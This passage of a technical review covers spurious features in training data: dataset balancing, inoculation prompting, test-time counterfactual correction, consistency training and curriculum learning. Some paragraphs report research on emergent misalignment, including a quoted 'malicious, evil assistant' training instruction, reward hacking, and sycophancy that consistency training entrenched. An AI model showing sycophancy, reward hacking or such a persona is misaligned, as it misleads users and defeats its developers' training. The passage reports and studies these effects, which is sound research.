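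An uninformative word would be this far from an even split about once in 16,000 cases, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. But z grows with the number of occurrences, so it doesn't measure how useful the word is as a shortcut. The same 60% share gives a z of 1.3 with 40 occurrences and 12.6 with 4,000. If the people writing the examples have consistent habits, collecting more data from them will push more words over any fixed threshold.

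Schwartz and Stanovsky objected in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that full balance is neither attainable nor desirable. These four reviews meet the single-word standard:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| not good | negative |
| bad | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the three words appears once with each label, but the pair "not bad" still predicts the label perfectly. If we balanced pairs too, we would have to label some copies of "not bad" negative, and nothing would be left to learn. A designer has to stop balancing at some level between single words and whole texts, and features above that level can still be spurious.

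Classifying these reviews is also a small parity task, since the label depends on whether the total count of "not" and "bad" is even or odd. Longer parities are hard for transformers to learn, so removing all simple correlations can also make the intended rule harder to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky questioned whether balance is desirable, because people rely on default meanings and world knowledge when the context leaves something open. A model that has learned that "good" is usually positive will make better guesses about unclear reviews. They suggested giving models richer context and letting them decline to answer when they are unsure.

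*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature should change the answer, which this dispute had confused.

| | Changing it changes the right answer | Changing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the label** | "wonderful" | the name of an admired director |
| **Does not predict it** | "not" in the four reviews above | "Tuesday" |

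The z test flags the whole upper row, but only the director's name is a spurious feature. The word "not" passes the test even though inserting it reverses the label. Eisenstein concluded that correlations alone cannot identify the dangerous features, because nearly every word in real data has some correlation with the label. Someone who knows the task well has to say which changes should affect the label.

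An experiment with *UNMASK* supports this distinction. In each of two sets of film reviews, it found ten patterns that strongly predicted the sentiment. Thirteen of the 20 appeared in enough examples to test whether BERT relied on them. Editing the reviews to remove a pattern but keep the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions for any of the 13, so it was following the sentiment and not those exact words. Balancing these patterns in one of the sets only lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9%. The single-word standard would still have required this balancing. The experiment was a single training run of one model.

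### Naming the shortcut in the training prompts

Rebalancing, filtering and rewriting all change how often a feature occurs with a label. Inoculation prompting instead leaves the answers as they are and changes the training prompts to include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. Developers then use the model without that instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish. Every training answer had both traits, so rebalancing would have required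 new data.

The researchers argue that this works because the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the model's error. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 1% normally and 95% when told to. The error on a Spanish training answer is then 99% without the instruction and 5% with it, so the instruction makes the push towards Spanish about 20 times weaker. The instruction acts like the small model in a product of experts, supplying the shortcut so that the main model does not have to learn it.

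Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a planted shortcut in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance were rated 3 or 4 and all others 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

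Developers can use this to choose an instruction before training. In the restaurant experiment, instructions that changed the original model's ratings more tended to work better as inoculations (correlation 0.90). In three other settings, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. This method failed for a model that had not learned to follow instructions, because no instruction brought out the behaviour but several still worked as inoculations.

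The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it, including one of insecure code. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated harmful answers to unrelated questions for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions can also fail because the model refuses to follow them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to bring out harmful advice often did not, and tried ten rephrasings to find a better one, which asked the model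 to play a villain.

A more serious problem is that the model can still show the behaviour when its input resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues' models gave harmful answers when prompted with "You write insecure code", which had not been part of their training and does not ask for harmful answers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews later work in which statements that resembled the training instruction triggered the behaviour even when they meant the opposite. The paper also cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

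Some of the effect may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke, whose 2026 work the same review cites, attribute part of it to using any fixed prompt in training and a different one afterwards. Both 2025 papers found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones, so the meaning clearly matters, but these tests do not rule out a smaller contribution from the change of prompt.

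*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to keep prompts other than the instruction from triggering the unwanted behaviour. It adds clean examples, without the behaviour, split about equally among four kinds of prompt: neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour, and direct negations of the instruction. These are minority examples that contradict a new shortcut, the rule that any prompt resembling the instruction calls for the unwanted behaviour.

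### Correcting the answer at test time

Users who cannot retrain a model can apply the idea behind counterfactual augmentation to its inputs. Matton and colleagues edit each test example to create one version for each possible value of the spurious feature, run the model on every version, and average the answers.

Suppose a biography's content makes it 80% likely that the person is a paralegal, and 95% of paralegals in the training data were women but only 5% of attorneys were. The content alone gives odds of 4 to 1. A model that has learned the correlation multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man:

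| Version of the biography | Odds | Predicted probability of "paralegal" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| Man | 0.21 to 1 | 17.4% |
| Equal average | – | 58.0% |

The average no longer depends on the person's gender, but it is closer to 50% than it should be. The right weights are the probabilities of each gender in the training data given the rest of the text, here 0.77 for a woman and 0.23 for a man. With these weights, the average is exactly 80%.

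Users do not know these weights, but they can estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. This works only if the model has learned both the training texts and the labels. Matton and colleagues therefore developed Select-CTTA, which checks for signs that the estimates are unreliable and uses equal weights if it finds any. In theory, equal weights still rank examples correctly because they preserve the order of the probabilities.

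The table gives the AUROC on the reversed test data for models fine-tuned on the whole text:

| Method | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Removing the cue from the input | 0.659 | 0.919 |
| Equal average | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Correction at test time nearly matched balanced training on occupations and slightly exceeded it on maths. But when the models were fine-tuned only on the labels, balanced training did better on maths, scoring 0.791 compared with 0.676 for test-time correction. Select-CTTA raised the maths score from 0.113 to 0.609 without fine-tuning, so the models were already deferring to the user's opinion before they were fine-tuned. Most of the benefit came from deleting the cue, so deletion alone may be the better choice where it is easy.

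The method requires users to know the shortcut and all its possible values. It also needs several model calls per answer and a reliable editor, which was Claude Opus for the biographies. The method does not change the model, so the shortcut returns whenever someone uses the model without the correction.

### Does making a model agree with itself help?

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs, or across several attempts at the same input, usually without correct labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models with planted faults, including the link between ambiance and high ratings.

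Five of their seven methods trained the model on its own selected or revised answers, such as those it was most confident about. These methods neither removed nor entrenched the planted shortcut. It became weaker in 50% of 173 runs, and the average change was less than 4 percentage points for every method. This is plausible because a model that always follows a shortcut already gives consistent answers, so training on them should change little.

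The other two methods compare an ordinary prompt with a version that contains a cue known to trigger the fault. One trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, which reduced errors from the planted shortcut by an average of 13.2 points. The other makes the model's internal activations similar for both prompts, and errors rose by 9.5 points. Neither result is reliable, because the first method helped in 14 of 20 runs and the second in 6 of 20, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

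Africa and Mani made models sycophantic, or prone to agreeing with users who are wrong, by training them on problems where the user was always right. The data contained no minority examples, in which the user was wrong. Consistency training then entrenched the sycophancy, which declined in only 25% of 174 runs. It increased mainly in models without instruction training. For Llama 3.1, the increase averaged 19.8 points in the base models and about zero in the instruction-tuned ones.

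Methods that draw labels from what a model represents as true have a similar weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used several such methods to classify political statements by either factual correctness or political leaning. Most methods found political leaning even when prompted for correctness, because leaning was more prominent in the model's representations. Adding labelled examples from an easier task or combining several predictors only sometimes helped.

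## Does the order of training examples matter?

Rebalancing, filtering and rewriting change which examples a model trains on. A curriculum, a deliberate order or changing mixture of training examples, can keep the same examples and change only when the model trains on them. Order can affect both how soon a network finds a rule and which rule it ends up with, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Many experiments measure only the first effect. In the compression account, order would make no difference, because a rule's score is a sum over all the examples, which is the same in any order.

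### Making a hidden parity visible

For parity tasks, we can calculate why a particular order helps. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the k hidden bits. When both values are equally common, no single bit is correlated with the label.

Now suppose that every bit has an average of m. With m = 0.8, for example, 90% of the bits are +1. The covariance between a bit and the label is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The label's average is m^k. Multiplying the label by a hidden bit cancels that bit, since (−1) · (−1) = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits with an average of m^(k−1). This gives

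hidden bit: m^(k−1) − m · m^k = m^(k−1) · (1 − m²)
any other bit: m · m^k − m · m^k = 0

For three hidden bits and m = 0.8, the covariance is 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 0.23. Each hidden bit now correlates with the label on its own, so a network can find the bits one at a time.

| Hidden bits | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.230 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.037 |
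| 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.033 |

With a strong bias, the covariance hardly depends on how many bits are hidden.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, built a curriculum on this. Their dataset contains a small share of biased inputs among many uniform ones. The network trains first on the biased inputs and then on the full dataset. The developer can pick out the biased inputs by counting the −1s in each, without knowing the hidden bits. If the data are shuffled instead, the network still trains on the biased inputs, but uniform ones make up most of every batch.

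A two-layer network can provably learn the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to the input length, d, if it trains on the biased inputs first. In the proof, the first layer trains on the biased inputs alone, after which its weights on the hidden bits are large and the others are close to zero. The second layer then trains on all the data. With shuffled data, any fully connected network of similar size needs at least about d² steps if there are six or more hidden bits and the share of biased inputs is below about 1/d⁴.

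For inputs of 100 bits, that share is one example in 100 million, so the curriculum would need an enormous dataset to collect enough of these examples. The lower bound also assumes that training adds noise to the gradients, and nobody has proved it for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Neither result covers transformers.

The experiments also used MLPs, but under less extreme conditions. The inputs had 100 bits, five of them hidden, and in the biased inputs 99% of the bits were +1. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed for near-perfect accuracy, most of all when 1% of the inputs were biased. When half were biased, it slowed training. It hardly helped with a target that added a two-bit parity to a six-bit one. Abbe and colleagues suggest that their curriculum mostly helps with the shortest component of a target.

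The better order helps the network learn faster, but the label follows the same parity in both orders. When the number of training steps is fixed, this speed can determine whether the network learns the rule at all, because a slower network may run out of steps first.

### An earlier task can select the mechanism

The order of training examples can also determine which of two mechanisms a model learns when both fit the final task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. For example, swapping the first two objects in A B C gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A. The models had to give the current order after each of 100 rearrangements.

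The models learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative mechanism, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements into a single equivalent rearrangement, so the number of rearrangements covered doubles with each layer. The other mechanism starts with a heuristic that computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then uses a similar merging process to choose among the rest.

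The heuristic is correct for sequences of any length, but the step that follows it is less reliable on sequences longer than those in training. As length increased, models with this mechanism often still correctly determined whether the number of swaps was even or odd after they had begun to get the order wrong. Models with the associative mechanism learned faster and were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

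Sometimes the shuffling of the training data alone determined which mechanism a model learned. Architecture and pretraining also mattered. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative mechanism and the heuristic, while Pythia, a family of open language models, tended towards the associative mechanism if pretrained and the heuristic if not.

Li and colleagues then gave models a different task before the main one, using three objects:

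- **Predicting even or odd.** Models trained first on whether the number of swaps was even or odd went on to learn the mechanism with the heuristic. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have leaned the other way.
- **Predicting text with topics.** The researchers generated documents whose "words" were the six possible rearrangements, with some more common in certain topics. Untrained models that first learned to predict these documents always learned the associative mechanism afterwards.
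- **Predicting random tokens.** This control left the proportions unchanged, so additional training does not by itself explain the other two results.

In this case, early training changed the final mechanism, not only how long it took to appear. The result also shows that teaching an easy part of a problem first can be risky. Parity (even or odd) is a correct and useful part of the answer, but learning it first led the models to the less robust solution. However, the earlier tasks added new training data, so the experiment did more than reorder the same examples.

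### Diverse examples first

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested the effect of order more directly. When they presented diverse and repetitive trials of the picture task in random order, their transformers often learned to use both context and memory. In a further experiment, they kept the same two kinds of trial but put one kind in the first half of training and the other in the second.

No transformer learned both strategies well under either order. Those that started with diverse trials learned to use the context, then lost this ability as they memorised labels in the second half. Those that started with repetitive trials memorised labels first, then lost that ability as they learned to use the context. The combined index of both abilities stayed near zero across a wide range of Zipf exponents, including α = 4, where memorising should be very easy.

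The loss of the context strategy is the more surprising of the two, because the context still contained the answer in every repetitive trial and the model could have kept its strategy without making errors. In-context learning faded similarly in the Omniglot experiments. A transformer can therefore lose a rule it learned early even if the rule still fits the data. Biderman and colleagues note that data seen later in training generally influence a model's behaviour more.

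People responded differently. Two groups of 50 did the same trials in opposite orders, with α = 2 for the repetitive part. As the researchers had predicted before collecting the data, the group that began with diverse trials was better at using the context with new pictures. It also followed the context more often in the conflict test. People who had begun by memorising had trouble finding the rule. Both groups remembered labels about equally well, so finding the rule first evidently didn't stop people from memorising.

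The evidence that this order helped individual people acquire both abilities is weaker. The combined index was higher for the diverse-first group (p = 0.036), but the Bayes factor was close to 1, so the data fit a difference and no difference about equally well. Groups that alternated between diverse and repetitive blocks did not differ significantly from any other group. For transformers, by contrast, mixing the two kinds of trial throughout training was clearly better than presenting either kind first.

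### Repeating a small subset

Developers also influence the timing of examples by deciding how often to repeat each one. They train large language models on most of the pretraining text only once, assuming that new data are better than repeated data. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found cases where this assumption is wrong.

One of their tasks was to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. For 8 and 9, the product is 72, so the answer is 5. They trained small transformers on 600 million examples in total, counting repeats, and varied how many of those were distinct. They always tested the models on new problems.

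| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models with unlimited data always answered 0. When training continued to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million different examples reached 99%, but none with unlimited data did. Longer training also meant more repetition in the fixed set, where each example now appeared about 20 times.

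Repetition can even help when only a small, randomly chosen part of the data is repeated. In a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed set of 50,000 and generated the rest afresh. Each example in the fixed set appeared about 3,000 times. The models learned to recognise an average of 67 of the divisors from 1 to 100, compared with 25 when every example was new.

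Choosing the repeated examples by difficulty or type was at best marginally better than choosing them at random, and replacing them regularly made no difference. But each batch of 64 examples had to include both repeated and new ones. When each batch contained only one kind, the models failed to learn, even though the overall proportions were the same. Mixing the examples was also what worked in the picture task.

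Repetition led to memorising when the set of different examples was too small. On the divisor task, models trained on only 1 million examples were among the best early in training, with about 20 divisors correct when models with larger sets had 13. They then stalled at 21, and their loss on new problems rose while their training loss kept falling. Models trained on 25 million examples, with less repetition, learned more slowly but reached 62.

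The frequently repeated set of 50,000 examples would be small enough to memorise on its own. But in the mixed training, three quarters of the examples were new, and a model could predict those only by learning something general. At high α, the skewed picture data had too few new items to have the same effect. Repetition thus seems to help a model learn a rule when it cannot memorise most of what it sees, and to encourage memorisation when it can.

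It is unclear why repetition helps. The benefit is not limited to these two tasks, since a smaller dataset also helped Paren's transformers learn a parity in a fixed number of steps. Results for language are less encouraging. Charton and Kempe cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating part of the training text harmed language models. In a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, up to four passes through the data were about as good as new text, but further passes helped less and less. Web text also contains many unintended duplicates, so language models may already get some of the benefit. Charton and Kempe suggest repeating a random subset during fine-tuning, where the data contain fewer duplicates, but they did not test this.

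### Skills appear in a similar order anyway

A curriculum for language models would ideally present skills in the order in which a model can learn them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such an order in existing models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested saved versions of each model on 91 small tasks and recorded when its accuracy first passed 80%.

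The models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to words. They learned translation and other tasks that need knowledge later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, although one had trained mainly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

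Some tasks combined two others. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires producing the "-ing" form and capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. A model can therefore sometimes do a combined task before it can reliably do one of the parts, at least when that part is tested in its own prompt.

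The agreement between models also depends on how "learned" is defined. The correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, rather than a fixed threshold of 80%. They argue that the fixed threshold is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold may also partly measure difficulty, since almost any model will pass 80% on an easy task early in training.

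This study did not vary the order of the training data, so it cannot show whether matching a curriculum to this sequence would help. But it suggests that models do not need a curriculum to learn simple skills before complex ones.

### Sorting the text for pretraining

Trials that varied the order mostly found gains in training speed. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They ranked texts by six measures of difficulty, including length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses. They compared several easy-to-hard schedules with random order, using average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

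The better schedules matched the performance of random order in 18 to 45% fewer steps. The 45% figure overstates the saving, because it counts the steps needed to reach 99.5% of the best random-order score. When the researchers sorted all the data strictly from easy to hard, most of the advantage had shrunk or disappeared by the end of training. Sorting by variety of vocabulary did best, and its peak score was 1.8% above random order's.

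When training cycled through the examples from easy to hard ten times, ranking them by compressibility raised the best score by 2.2%, and ranking by length also helped, but the other four measures did no better than random order or slightly worse. The largest lasting gain, up to 3.5%, came from using a curriculum only as a warm-up before shuffled training.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the strict-order experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one model per ordering, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between two random shuffles. Comparing many schedules and measures also makes it likely that a few will look good by luck.

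Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens, and used the same text samples in every condition. They ordered the samples by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. Most of the models had 14 to 410 million parameters, and a more limited comparison included models with 1 billion.

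A statistical analysis of the smallest models' weights divided training into five phases. The models went through the same phases whatever the order of the data, but spent different amounts of time in each. With shuffled data, the loss of small models eventually began to rise again as their output layers became unstable. Sorting the data largely prevented this instability in models with up to 160 million parameters but made little difference in larger ones.

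When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order for a small model, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. But the output layer still ended up more stable than with shuffled data, so sorting in either direction apparently adds some stability.

Elgaar and Amiri's grammar tests each cover one construction, so they come closer than benchmark averages to showing whether a curriculum changed the rules a model learned. Sorting training examples by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question formed with words like "what" by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points. The order therefore left lasting differences in what the models could do, though some were smaller in larger models.

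We cannot attribute these differences to difficulty, because sorting also changed when the models saw each kind of source. The frequency curriculum started with rare words, and therefore with a lot of computer code, and left much of the ordinary web text until late. Its models may have done badly on some constructions because they saw too little everyday English early on. Sorting the texts within each source, while keeping the mix of sources constant, would show whether difficulty has its own effect.
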